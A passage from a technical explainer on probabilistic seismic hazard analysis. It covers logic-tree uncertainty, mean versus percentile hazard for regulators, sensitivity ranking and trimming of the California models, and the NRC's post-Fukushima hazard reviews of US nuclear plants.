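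The first conclusion is correct, but the second goes too far. For a bet on the next toss, 0.54 is the fair price in both cases, and neither the median nor the mode can replace it. The two cases differ only when a bet covers several tosses. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.29 if the coin changes each time and 0.33 if it stays the same, because a first head is evidence that the coin belongs to Tom, which raises the chance of a second head from 0.54 to 0.61.

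The example also weakens the Academies' charge that percentiles are arbitrary. Marzocchi and colleagues first specify a set of data, such as whether shaking at one site passes a given level each year. The long-run frequency in that set is the aleatory part, and ignorance of that frequency is the epistemic part. By this rule, the source and ground-motion models in the six-branch example belong in the tree, because an error in them would repeat every year, and the lower two rows of the table above are mistakes. The rule is harder to follow in practice because some of the ground-motion scatter recorded at many sites comes from lasting differences between those sites. That part would not vary from year to year at any one site, and separating it takes data that many regions lack.

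### Many sites or years that share one unknown curve

The same distinction matters for a regulator responsible for many plants. Imagine 100 plants operating for 100 years, or 10,000 site-years. They all have the same unknown hazard curve, but they are far enough apart that no earthquake shakes two of them. If the regulator treats the mean frequency as known, the chance of at least one exceedance of 0.3 g is 1 − e^(−2.37), or 0.91. But the mean is uncertain, so the correct calculation finds the chance for each end branch and then averages:

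$$\sum_i W_i\left(1 - e^{-10{,}000\,\lambda_i}\right) = 0.69$$

| Over 10,000 site-years | Mean treated as known | Averaged over the six branches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of exceedances | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Chance of eight or more | 0.003 | 0.075 |

The expected number of exceedances is the same, but shared uncertainty makes the extremes more likely. The plants may all be on a high branch or all on a low one, and on a low one there will probably be no exceedance. A government worried that a single accident would end its nuclear program would overestimate the danger by using the mean alone. An insurance fund that could pay for seven accidents but not eight would underestimate its chance of failure by a factor of more than 20.

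For one plant, the difference hardly matters. The chance of an exceedance in a single year is 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ by either method, and over a 60-year life it is 1.41 percent by the first and 1.40 percent by the second. The error grows with the expected number of exceedances. The mean is therefore enough for nearly every question about one site at these frequencies, but not for questions about a fleet, a country or a very long period, unless the loss is proportional to the number of events.

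### A mean that may change

The mean is also not enough when the hazard estimate may change during a project's life, according to a 1995 study by Veneziano that the Academies cite. The owner should then consider both the present mean and how much the estimate could change. If important new evidence is unlikely in that time, the owner should decide on the present mean alone.

Suppose a regulator requires a mean frequency below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The six-branch site passes at 2.37 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that recordings over the next decade will show which ground-motion model is right. The mean will then become 0.42 × 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.3, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.4, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.3. The average of these is still 2.37 × 10⁻⁴, but there is a 30 percent chance that the mean will exceed the limit and the owner will have to strengthen a finished plant. Strengthening it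 would cost much more than a lower estimate would save. An owner who builds in extra strength at the start is therefore not irrational, even though the present mean meets the limit.

The spread matters to the owner only to the extent that future evidence could resolve the uncertainty. If nobody will ever learn which ground-motion model is right, the mean hazard will not change and the owner can ignore the spread.

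Forecasting how a mean will move requires even more analysis than a SSHAC study, and the Academies did not recommend trying. They suggested publishing each expert's own mean hazard as a rough substitute. For Experts A and B, who disagreed about ground motion in the example of combining experts, the means were 0.52 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.18 × 10⁻⁴. Comparing them shows a decision maker how much the mean hazard could change depending on which expert turns out to be right. The Academies acknowledged that this assumes new evidence will prove one of the current experts right.

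They also thought that a study needing only the mean could be simpler, because best-estimate models often give a hazard close to it. But such a study still needs a careful tree. Best-estimate models can give a hazard far from the mean when the branches are skewed, as in the six-branch example, where G2 alone gives far too low a value. Ake, of the NRC, warns that failing to capture the epistemic uncertainty in the inputs can bias the mean.

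### Ensemble modeling

Marzocchi and colleagues treat the branches as a sample and fit a continuous distribution to them, a method they call ensemble modeling. The method can also use a collection of separate hazard studies instead of a logic tree.

Their Italian example combines five earthquake-rate models with three ground-motion models, making 15 branches with arbitrary weights. They applied it to Cosenza, in one of the most hazardous parts of Italy, and to Bologna, where the hazard is moderate. For each city, they fitted a beta distribution to the branches' estimates of the probability that peak ground acceleration will exceed a given level within 50 years (0.15 g for Cosenza). In a statistical test, the fitted distribution did not differ significantly from the branches in either city. Repeating the fit at many levels of shaking produces smooth percentile curves. The band between the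 10th and 90th percentiles should contain the true hazard curve with 80 percent probability.

With so few branches, the range is misleadingly narrow. If the true value is like one more draw from the distribution that produced 15 equally weighted branches, it has a 2/16 chance, or about 13 percent, of lying outside their range. For six branches the chance is 2/7, or 29 percent. A tree's highest and lowest branches are therefore not limits on the hazard, even if the experts chose every branch well.

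The Californian forecast has 7,200 branches, so neighboring results for Los Angeles are so close together that fitting a curve to them hardly matters. For Redding, a single beta distribution fills the gap between the two groups of results. Analysts who want to keep the gap can fit a flexible curve with two peaks, which is nearly the same as using the branch percentiles.

The percentiles depend on which distribution the analyst fits. A beta distribution fitted to the six-branch example has a median of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and an 85th percentile of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. For a lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance, the values are about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. Both medians are well above the tree's own 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, so the median is less stable than its defenders suggest once the analyst stops treating the six branches as the only possibilities. The mean stays at 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ because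 the method takes it directly from the branches.

Ensemble modeling is most useful for comparing sites. Two cities can have the same mean hazard but very different spreads, and a future study is more likely to change the mean for the city with the wider spread. A continuous distribution also makes statistical tests against observations more meaningful.

### What regulators ask for

Bommer reports that users of these studies rely most on the mean hazard curve. The NRC uses it for design and also asks for the percentile curves. Using the mean suits an agency whose target is an annual frequency of damage, because the mean hazard combined with the plant's mean vulnerability gives the mean frequency of damage. The agency adds its safety margin separately through the design factor.

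Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) builds part of its safety margin into the hazard estimate. Its current safety principles set the design level for natural hazards at 1 in 10,000 per year, "conservatively evaluated", as Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2020) summarized them. ONR's *Seismic Hazards* (2021), a guide for inspectors, calls for the full uncertainty distribution at that frequency and treats the 84th percentile as the starting point for deciding how conservative to be. Inspectors then consider how rigorous the study was, how much it depended on expert judgment, and how fast the shaking increases toward 1 in 100,000 per year. They also consider the margin in the whole design process, so a standard design with a large margin can make up for a less conservative hazard estimate. A nuclear power plant should withstand at least 0.1 g, even if the study gives a lower value.

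Under a percentile rule, how an analyst separates aleatory from epistemic uncertainty affects safety. Bommer warns that an analyst who treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatory scatter will probably underestimate the shaking that ONR expects plants to consider. The 85th percentile in the table for the six-branch example likewise falls from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ as uncertainty moves out of the logic tree.

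The mean can also be a more cautious choice than the 84th percentile. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher when *s* exceeds 2, which happens if σ_μ is 0.6 and the hazard curve has a slope of 3.5. Most of the thirty studies had a σ_μ between 0.3 and 0.6, so this would be unusual at 1 in 10,000 per year, but it becomes more likely for rarer shaking at poorly understood sites. A regulator that relied on the percentile would accept a higher expected frequency of damage at such sites.

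ONR's draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* would let operators define a natural hazard at any frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, with a degree of conservatism that they must justify. In the six-branch example, the 85th percentile at 1 in 10,000 and the mean at about 1 in 17,000 both give 0.52 g, so an operator could reach the same design with either. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced a consultation from July 27 to September 18 and a final version in December 2026.

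Percentiles are also becoming available outside nuclear regulation. *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models* (Kwong and Jaiswal, 2023) presents a method for generating approximate percentile curves for California and Hawaii, along with an open-source tool for exploring them. An insurer with thousands of buildings in one state faces the fleet problem and cannot tell from a map of mean hazard alone how likely its worst years are.

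## Finding the branches that dominate the uncertainty

Whether a regulator uses the mean or a percentile, the team that built the logic tree needs to know which earthquakes cause most of the hazard and which uncertain choices cause most of the spread among the end branches. The answers can be very different, because experts may agree about the most dangerous fault and disagree about a minor one.

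### Deaggregation

Deaggregation divides the mean hazard among the earthquakes that produce it. The share that comes from source *j* is

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\sum_i W_i\,\lambda_{ij}}{\bar{\lambda}}$$

where λ_ij is the annual frequency with which source *j* produces shaking above the chosen level on end branch *i*, *W_i* is the branch's weight, and λ̄ is the mean hazard.

In the six-branch example, suppose that S1 and S2 contain the same distant fault and nearby zone of scattered earthquakes. Under G2, the fault exceeds 0.3 g at a frequency of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year in both source models. The zone adds 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ in S1 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in S2, so the totals are still 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The fault contributes 57 percent of the mean hazard and the zone 43 percent. But the two source models differ only in the zone, so research on the fault would not help settle the choice between them.

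Analysts usually divide the shares further by magnitude, distance and epsilon, the number of standard deviations by which the shaking exceeds the median. For Fault A at 1 g, epsilon is 1.72. Engineers use these details to choose earthquake recordings for testing a design. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2024) deaggregated the hazard at a Los Angeles site for slow shaking (a period of 5 seconds) at a level with about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being exceeded each year. Local faults contributed about 98 percent of the hazard and background earthquakes about 2 percent.

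### Tornado plots and variance shares

A tornado plot ranks the nodes of a logic tree by their effect on the result. Each node has a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. In one version, the analyst holds a node at each of its branches in turn, and the bar runs from the lowest to the highest resulting mean hazard. Holding the node at G3, for example, gives a mean equal to the average source frequency, 1.4, times 4.

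| Node | Mean hazard with each branch (10⁻⁴ per year) | Length of bar | Share of the variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-motion model | 0.42, 1.40, 5.60 | 5.18 | 90% |
| Source model | 1.69, 3.38 | 1.69 | 10% |

The last column comes from a different method, which divides the variance of the end branches among the nodes. In this tree the ground-motion factors multiply the source frequencies, so their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms. The source node contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × (ln 2)² = 0.115 and the ground-motion node contributes 1.008.

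The ground-motion node alone accounts for 79 percent of the variance of the frequency itself, the source node alone for 12 percent, and the interaction between them for the remaining 9 percent. The nodes interact because switching from S1 to S2 adds only 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ to the frequency under G1 but 4 × 10⁻⁴ under G3. Statisticians therefore also calculate a total Sobol index for each node, which adds all of the node's interactions to its individual share. The index is 88 percent for the ground-motion node and 21 percent for the source node, and the two add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction.

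Bar lengths don't depend on the branch weights. If the experts added G4, which multiplies the source frequencies by 30, the ground-motion bar would extend to 42 × 10⁻⁴ even if G4 had a weight of only 0.02. An example in the NRC's 2018 guide shows the weights by drawing each branch as a symbol whose size is proportional to its weight.

A node's share of the variance is also a poor guide to whether resolving it could change a decision. Suppose again that a regulator requires a mean frequency below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Research that identified the right source model would have a 40 percent chance of raising the mean to 3.38 × 10⁻⁴, which fails. Research that identified the right ground-motion model would have a 30 percent chance of producing a failing result. Resolving the source-model node is therefore more likely to reverse the approval, even though that node contributes only a tenth of the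 variance, but the mean would exceed the limit by much more if G3 proved right.

### Global sensitivity from derivatives

Tornado plots suit a tree with a few nodes, but a hazard calculation also depends on dozens of coefficients inside each model, and rerunning it for every coefficient takes too long. An analyst can instead calculate how fast the hazard changes with each input, which is the derivative of the hazard with respect to that input. In *Sensitivity of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Obtained by Algorithmic Differentiation*, Molkenthin, Scherbaum and colleagues tested whether a computer could feasibly calculate these derivatives by applying the chain rule to every step of the hazard calculation. When the program works backward from the result, it gets the derivatives for all the inputs with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

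A derivative describes only one point, however. Kucherenko, in *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*, warns that it varies from point to point if the model is nonlinear or its inputs interact. In the six-branch example, the derivative of the hazard with respect to the source frequency is 0.3 under G1 and 4 under G3. Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis solves this by averaging the squared derivative over the whole range of the inputs. The documentation for the software package aquakin defines the measure as

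$$\nu_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

where *f* is the result and *z_j* is an input. Its main use is to put a ceiling on the total Sobol index. For an input with a uniform distribution over a range of width *L_j*, the ceiling is

$$S_j^{total} \le \frac{L_j^2\,\nu_j}{\pi^2\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

Derivatives require continuous inputs, so this version of the example takes the logarithm of the source frequency as uniform between the S1 and S2 values, a width of 0.69, and the logarithm of the ground-motion factor as uniform between the G1 and G3 values, a width of 2.59. If *f* is the logarithm of the hazard, both derivatives are 1 everywhere, because a 1 percent rise in either the frequency or the factor raises the hazard by 1 percent. The derivatives alone would therefore rank the inputs as equal, but the ceiling also depends on the widths. It is 8 percent for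 the source frequency, whose exact share is 6.7 percent, and 113 percent for ground motion, whose exact share is 93.3 percent.

The method is best at ruling inputs out, because an upper bound of 8 percent on an input's share of the variance means the input is minor, while a bound above 100 percent is uninformative. *Derivative‐Based Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2017) brought these upper bounds to seismic hazard, using automatic differentiation to compute the derivatives. The method cannot rank a choice between separate theories, because a derivative requires an input that varies continuously. A team still needs tornado plots or variance shares for those nodes.

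### Trimming the California models

The most thoroughly studied logic trees are those of the successive versions of the Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF). The second version, UCERF2, has 480 branches, so combining it with four ground-motion models requires 1,920 hazard calculations for each site. In *Trimming the UCERF2 hazard logic tree*, Porter, Field and Milner (2012) looked for nodes they could fix at one branch without much changing the estimated average yearly cost of repairing earthquake damage to California's single-family wood-frame houses.

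They sorted the 1,920 results, took the 960th as a baseline, and changed one node at a time.

| Node | Range of yearly loss (billions of dollars) | Swing |
|---|---|---|
| How the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one | 0.76–1.33 | 0.57 |
| Ground-motion model | 1.21–1.51 | 0.30 |
| Magnitude for a given rupture area | 1.02–1.22 | 0.20 |
| Whether the main faults break in fixed segments | 1.11–1.22 | 0.11 |
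| Whether smaller faults can join in one rupture | 1.22–1.27 | 0.05 |
| Deformation model, which sets fault slip rates | 1.22–1.25 | 0.03 |
| Method of fitting earthquake rates on the main faults | 1.20–1.22 | 0.02 |
| *b*-value for smaller faults | 1.21–1.22 | 0.01 |

Porter and colleagues kept the top three nodes and fixed the rest, which left 40 branches. The mean loss fell from $1.21 billion to $1.17 billion, an error of 3 percent. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.25 for both the full and the reduced tree. When they instead fixed the top three nodes and let the others vary, the coefficient was only 0.02.

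The trimmed tree also passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two cumulative distributions by the largest gap between them. This is weak evidence, since a tree with 40 branches can pass with a gap of about 21 percentage points. Porter and colleagues also judged that the nodes interact only mildly, but in their results the choices appear to amplify one another. Adding up all the upward steps from the baseline gives $1.70 billion, while the highest of the 1,920 results is $2.05 billion.

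A statewide total also hides local effects. Porter and colleagues suggest that the deformation models hardly affect the total because they mostly divide the same slip differently between faults, so increases on some faults cancel decreases on others. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the changes would not cancel out for a house or a reactor beside one of those faults.

In the next version, UCERF3, hazard at individual sites does depend heavily on slip rates. Powers, Shome and Petersen (2017), in *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard*, calculated all 21,600 branches of the 2014 national model's California tree, which combines 1,440 UCERF3 branches with 15 for ground motion, and labeled each result with the branches that produced it. Across 40 sites and four measures of shaking, slip rates and ground-motion models had the most influence, while the maximum magnitude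 of earthquakes away from known faults and the way slip tapers toward the ends of a rupture had little.

For peak ground acceleration in downtown Los Angeles, the node that contributed most to the uncertainty was the one where the USGS adds a higher and a lower copy of each ground-motion model. The histogram of results has three peaks, one for each of the node's three branches. The USGS decides partly by judgment how much higher and lower to make the copies, so the largest part of the spread at this site depends partly on that judgment.

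Adding a ground-shaking model and two maps of soil stiffness to the time-dependent version of UCERF3 brings its logic tree to 172,800 branches. One-at-a-time plots suit numerical inputs better than unordered choices between theories, so Porter, Field and Milner (2017) developed a search method in *Trimming a hazard logic tree with a new model-order-reduction technique*. It tries fixing every node at every value, makes the cut that changes the distribution of losses least, and repeats the search on the smaller tree. Porter, Milner and Field (2024), in *Trimming the UCERF3-TD logic tree*, applied the method to rare losses in a portfolio of insured homes and cut the tree to as few as 15 branches, which reduced a 24-hour supercomputer calculation to moments.

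| Yearly chance of a loss this large | Branches left | Nodes that must still vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | Ground-motion model, added uncertainty, deformation model, magnitude scaling, location of background earthquakes |
| 1 in 250 | 15 | Ground-motion model, added uncertainty |
| 1 in 400 | 60 | Ground-motion model, added uncertainty, deformation model |
| 1 in 550 | 15 | Ground-motion model, added uncertainty |
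| 1 in 2,500 | 60 | Ground-motion model, added uncertainty, deformation model |

The deformation model drops out at 1 in 250, returns at 1 in 400 and drops out again at 1 in 550. Nothing about faults would explain that pattern, so the node probably sits close to the search's cutoff, which requires the mean and the coefficient of variation to stay within 5 percent. Those limits constrain the search more than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does, because with 15 branches the test would accept a gap of 42 percentage points between distributions at the level used here. Porter and colleagues recommend the 1-in-250 tree for general use and describe the added uncertainty, which they could never remove, as apparently "improperly posed".

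### The 2023 US national model

The 2023 national model has new nodes for the source model. *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, from the developers of the open-source hazard program OpenSHA, compares the mean hazard under each alternative at these nodes. The figures below are absolute differences between maps, averaged over locations, in the peak acceleration with a 2 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years.

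| Choice in the source model | Average difference between alternatives |
|---|---|
| How to spread past earthquakes into a smooth map of future ones | 25.1% |
| Total rate of earthquakes in the region | 19.8% |
| How to remove aftershocks from the catalog | 12.5% |
| Deformation model | 11.7% |
| How easily ruptures pass between fault segments | 5.4% |
| Maximum magnitude away from known faults | 4.3% |
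| *b*-value for large earthquakes on faults | 4.3% |
| Magnitude for a given rupture size | 3.1% |
| How closely to fit evidence of prehistoric earthquakes | 0.8% |

Background earthquakes dominate this list partly because a random location is usually far from a fast-moving fault. The smoothing node shifts hazard from place to place without changing the total much. Maps for its two alternatives differ from the overall mean by 9 and 13 percent in absolute terms, but by less than 1 percent when increases and decreases cancel. This choice therefore matters to the owner of one building but very little to an insurer with houses across the whole region.

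The comparison does not account for branch weights either. Hazard under the Evans deformation model differs from the overall mean by 21 percent on average, compared with 3 to 8 percent for the other four. OpenSHA therefore also maps how much deleting each branch would change the mean, which depends on the branch's weight as well as its hazard.

Petersen and colleagues calculated percentile curves for five cities. At the same 2 percent level, the shaking at the 95th percentile was about two to three times that at the 5th. For the California sites, source models and ground-motion models often contributed about equally to the spread, but their shares varied with the location, the shaking period and the annual frequency. The added ground-motion uncertainty was again important in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Petersen and colleagues warn that they may have overstated it by applying the same high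 or low copy to every earthquake at once, which widens the range.

### Why the ranking changes

The ground-motion node's share of the uncertainty depends on the annual frequency. Hazard curves usually steepen as shaking becomes rarer, and on a steeper curve a given difference in predicted shaking produces a larger difference in frequency. In the six-branch example, the ground-motion node accounts for 90 percent of the variance in log frequency where the slope is 2.5. If the three ground-motion models keep the same spread in shaking and S2 still doubles the frequency, the node's share is 76 percent where the slope is 1.5 and 94 percent where it is 3.5. Ground motion therefore tends to matter more at the low frequencies that concern nuclear engineers.

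The branches that dominate the uncertainty depend on the shaking period, because small, nearby earthquakes produce rapid shaking but little slow shaking. In the 2014 model for Los Angeles, the method of smoothing background earthquakes was the second most influential node for peak acceleration. In the 2023 deaggregation, background earthquakes contributed only 2 percent of the city's hazard at 5 seconds, so even doubling their rate would hardly change it.

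Nodes that seem to have little effect when an analyst tests them one at a time can also matter in combination. Suppose the six-branch site has another distant fault, with one node for whether it can produce a magnitude 8 earthquake and another for whether the crust absorbs seismic waves slowly. Each answer has a weight of 0.5, and the fault's contribution is the same on all six branches.

| | Fast absorption | Slow absorption |
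|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 at most | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Magnitude 8 possible | 0.1 | 2.0 |

From a baseline of magnitude 7 and fast absorption, changing either node alone raises the total mean frequency of exceeding 0.3 g by about 3 percent, from 2.39 to 2.47 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Changing both raises it by 83 percent. An analyst who tested the nodes only one at a time might reasonably fix both at the baseline, which would understate the weighted mean of 2.92 × 10⁻⁴ by 18 percent. Conditional means would show the interaction because they average over the other node. The mean is 3.42 × 10⁻⁴ with magnitude 8 possible and 2.43 × 10⁻⁴ without it.

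### Pruning and pinching

Analysts are tempted to use these rankings to shrink large trees. Pruning removes branches with little influence and gives their weight to the others. Pinching merges branches that have similar effects. The table shows both methods applied to the source node of the six-branch example, the node a tornado plot would rank last.

| Tree | Mean (10⁻⁴ per year) | Median | 85th percentile | Highest branch |
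|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, six branches | 2.37 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Pruned to S1 | 1.69 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pruned to S2 | 3.38 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| S1 and S2 pinched to their average | 2.37 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Keeping only S1 leaves the median and 85th percentile unchanged but lowers the mean by 29 percent, even though the node accounts for only a tenth of the variance. Pinching the node instead preserves the mean but distorts the percentiles. The safe way to simplify the node therefore depends on which statistic the regulator will use.

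Barani, Spallarossa and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Sensitivity analysis of parameters for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment of western Liguria*, a study of northwestern Italy, that later logic trees could leave out parameters with little or no effect. The NRC's 2018 guide, however, discourages pruning and pinching, mainly because a hazard analyst who removes branches to save time changes a model that the experts are supposed to own. The guide also warns about nodes that matter only in combination. A team that merges two nodes can no longer test either one separately.

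The NRC would rather have the project buy more computing power. If that is not enough, the analyst can simplify the integration for distant sources, for example by not varying the depth of earthquakes tens of kilometers away, after checking that this does not change the results. If the tree itself has to shrink, the team should decide how.

To save time when computing percentile curves for New York City, Petersen and colleagues averaged over the 17 NGA-East models and 14 others instead of running each one. The mean hazard from the 2018 model lay close to the 5th percentile of the resulting range. The range was also narrower than at the other cities, which they attribute to these simplifications. A reader who saw only the curves could conclude that seismologists know the hazard better in New York than in San Francisco.

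### Using the ranking without tuning the weights

The NRC wants teams to use rankings to decide which data to collect and where to spend their remaining effort. In the six-branch example, settling the source model would cut the standard deviation of the log frequency by only 5 percent, from 1.06 to 1.00, while settling the ground-motion model would cut it by 68 percent. But a node's share of the uncertainty measures only the possible benefit of settling it, not how long that would take. Dating a fault's old ruptures may take a season, whereas strong recordings from large earthquakes near the site may not be available for decades.

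The ranking also reflects only the uncertainty that the experts put into the tree. UCERF2 used a single maximum magnitude of 7 for background earthquakes in California, so no sensitivity test of the tree's branches could flag that value. In 2010 the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, just across the Mexican border, reached magnitude 7.2 and did not stay strictly on a mapped fault. UCERF3 then gave the limit its own node, with values from 7.3 to 7.9. The new node had little effect on the hazard, but a team that studies only its top-ranked nodes would miss a similar mistake in an input with a larger effect.

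Experts who can see which branch controls the result can also see which weight to change to get a different one. If the sponsor hopes for a mean below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, moving 0.1 of the weight from G3 to G2 lowers it from 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.95 × 10⁻⁴, and experts could easily find a technical reason for such a small shift. The NRC accepts that feedback can introduce unintentional bias. It recommends showing normalized results early in the project but wants the team to see the actual hazard at the third workshop, because the experts need it to finish their models. It also says that the results don't justify artificially narrowing a model.

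Changing a weight after feedback can be legitimate. While building UCERF3, the working group found that one deformation model, an average of several models that treat the crust as rigid blocks, gave alarmingly high slip rates along the edges of the blocks. It halved that model's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 and moved the difference to another model based on satellite measurements of ground movement. The group made the change because of slip rates, which geologists can check against the faults, and the same reason would have applied if the change had raised the hazard. The NRC likewise recommends testing how branches affect intermediate results such as earthquake rates, as well as the final hazard.

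The review panel can look for tuning by comparing the weights in the preliminary and final hazard input documents. If the weights changed mostly on the branches at the top of the tornado plot, and mostly in the direction the sponsor prefers, the panel should ask what new evidence justified each change.

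## The large studies for US nuclear plants after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan raised a 14-meter tsunami that wrecked reactors at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. On March 12, 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told every operating US plant in a letter, *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012), to recalculate its seismic hazard with current data and methods. The plants did so using logic trees from SSHAC studies, and the western plants had to commission new studies.

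The Fukushima accident gave urgency to a concern the NRC had been formally reviewing since June 2005. While reviewing applications for new reactors, its staff had noticed that updated models of earthquakes near Charleston, South Carolina, and New Madrid, Missouri, gave higher hazards than the designs of existing plants assumed. By September 2010 they had concluded that no plant was in immediate danger, but that the estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes had risen at some plants by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Seismic Reviews at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* describes the hazard estimates as still small but deserving more attention.

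The staff could not tell which equipment caused the added risk, because they had relied on the plants' reviews from the 1990s. In 1991 the agency had asked every plant to look for weaknesses to earthquakes, fires, high winds and floods. Almost all reported no seismic vulnerabilities, but 70 percent proposed improvements. According to the NRC, most had not reported completing them by 2012.

### Turning the mean hazard into a design spectrum

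A response spectrum gives the peak response of simple structures that sway at different natural frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). For each frequency, the analyst reads from the mean hazard curve the shaking that the site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding each year. Together these readings make a uniform hazard response spectrum (UHRS). The NRC multiplies this by the design factor described in the first section to get the ground motion response spectrum (GMRS), the shaking that a plant should withstand:

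$$\text{GMRS} = \text{UHRS}_{10^{-4}} \times \max\left(1,\ 0.6\,A_R^{0.8}\right), \qquad A_R = \frac{\text{UHRS}_{10^{-5}}}{\text{UHRS}_{10^{-4}}}$$

The analyst calculates the ratio *A_R* separately at each frequency.

In the six-branch example, with a hazard-curve slope of 2.5, the mean hazard gives 0.42 g at 1 in 10,000 per year and 1.06 g at 1 in 100,000. The ratio of the two is 2.51, so the factor is 0.6 × 2.51^0.8 = 1.25 and the design level is 1.25 × 0.42 g = 0.53 g.

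The factor is meant to keep the failure rate near 1 in 100,000 per year at any site. The guide assumes that a component built to NRC standards has less than about a 1 percent chance of failing at the design level and less than about a 10 percent chance at 1.5 times that level. If the component's strength has a lognormal distribution that just meets both conditions, its median strength is 2.47 times the design level, or 1.31 g in the example. Shaking at the site exceeds 1.31 g about 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ times per year. Allowing for the spread in strength (a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.39) multiplies this by about 1.6, giving a failure frequency of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Designing for 0.42 g without the factor would give 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, well above the target.

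On a steep hazard curve, where *A_R* is below 1.89, the factor is 1 and the 1-in-10,000 shaking is enough. The formula assumes that the hazard curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If *A_R* exceeds 4.2, the NRC considers that assumption invalid and accepts 45 percent of the 1-in-100,000 shaking instead. The two rules give the same result when *A_R* is 4.2, because the factor there is 1.89, which is 45 percent of 4.2.

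### Screening the plants

Each plant compared its new spectrum with its safe shutdown earthquake, the spectrum it was originally designed for. For older plants, that spectrum was usually based on the most severe earthquake on record near the site, with a margin added because the record was short. The NRC's *Screening and Prioritization Results Regarding Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2014) sets out what followed from the comparison. The NRC gave the most weight to the range from 1 to 10 Hz because it has the greatest potential effect on important structures and equipment.

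| New spectrum compared with the original design | What the plant had to do |
|---|---|
| Lower from 1 to 10 Hz | No seismic risk evaluation |
| Higher from 1 to 10 Hz | Quick check of shutdown equipment, check of the spent fuel pool and, in most cases, a seismic risk evaluation |
| Higher, but within the strength shown by an adequate 1990s review | Check of the spent fuel pool |
| Higher only above 10 Hz | Check of sensitive parts such as electrical relays |
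| Higher only below 2.5 Hz, at a low-hazard site | Check of parts such as water storage tanks |

A seismic probabilistic risk assessment, the most thorough risk evaluation, combines the hazard curves with the chance that each component fails at each level of shaking to estimate the annual frequency of core damage. Plants with smaller exceedances could ask for a simpler margin assessment, which estimates how much shaking the plant can withstand with high confidence.

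A plant whose new spectrum exceeded the old one was not in violation, because the NRC treated the new calculation as information and left each plant's legal design basis unchanged. The agency also pointed out that equipment is usually stronger than its design requires, but the margin varies from plant to plant, so the risk assessments were necessary.

### One source model for the central and eastern states

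The NRC, DOE and EPRI sponsored a Level 3 study to build a seismic source model for the central and eastern United States. The study began in 2008 and finished in early 2012, just in time for the reviews that followed Fukushima. About 60 sites with 96 reactors could use the same logic tree.

The tree has two main alternatives, which EPRI describes in separate chapters of the final report. One divides the region into a few large zones that differ mainly in the largest earthquake they could produce. The other uses smaller zones based on tectonic history. Both also include the places where large earthquakes have recurred, such as Charleston and New Madrid. The evidence for prehistoric earthquakes there includes sand deposits that liquefied during strong shaking. To estimate maximum magnitudes, the team started with a worldwide database of earthquakes in stable continental regions, because the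 local record is too short to show the largest possible event.

The NRC-sponsored *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2* (Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) used three alternative layouts for the Charleston source to calculate the hazard at the Savannah River Site, a DOE nuclear complex across the river from Vogtle. Each cell of the background zones had 24 alternative earthquake rates, and the team tested replacing them with a set of five. At an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, the Charleston source dominated the hazard for shaking at 1 Hz, while at 10 Hz the zone containing the site controlled the nearby hazard. Geologists can therefore reduce the uncertainty in slow shaking by studying Charleston, but to reduce it for rapid shaking they would also have to learn more about small, scattered earthquakes near the plant.

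The ground-motion part of the calculation caused more trouble. In its letter, the NRC referred eastern plants to EPRI equations from 2004 and 2006, and EPRI offered to update the equations if the agency extended the deadline by six months. In early 2013, NRC staff objected to EPRI's treatment of uncertainty and level of documentation, although EPRI had responded to its own peer review panel. The agency accepted the updated model that August, and the eastern plants submitted their results in March 2014.

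### Fitting a regional model to one plant

The experts who build a regional model cannot study the ground around every reactor, so each plant has to adapt the model to its own site, a step the NRC's 2018 guide calls refinement. For a new reactor, the NRC asks for increasingly detailed investigations within 320 km, 40 km, 8 km and 1 km. The owner then checks whether the findings, such as a fault missing from the regional model, would raise the hazard. In most cases a limited sensitivity study is enough to show that the regional logic tree still covers the evidence. If the study shows that the regional model underestimates the hazard, the owner must update the model.

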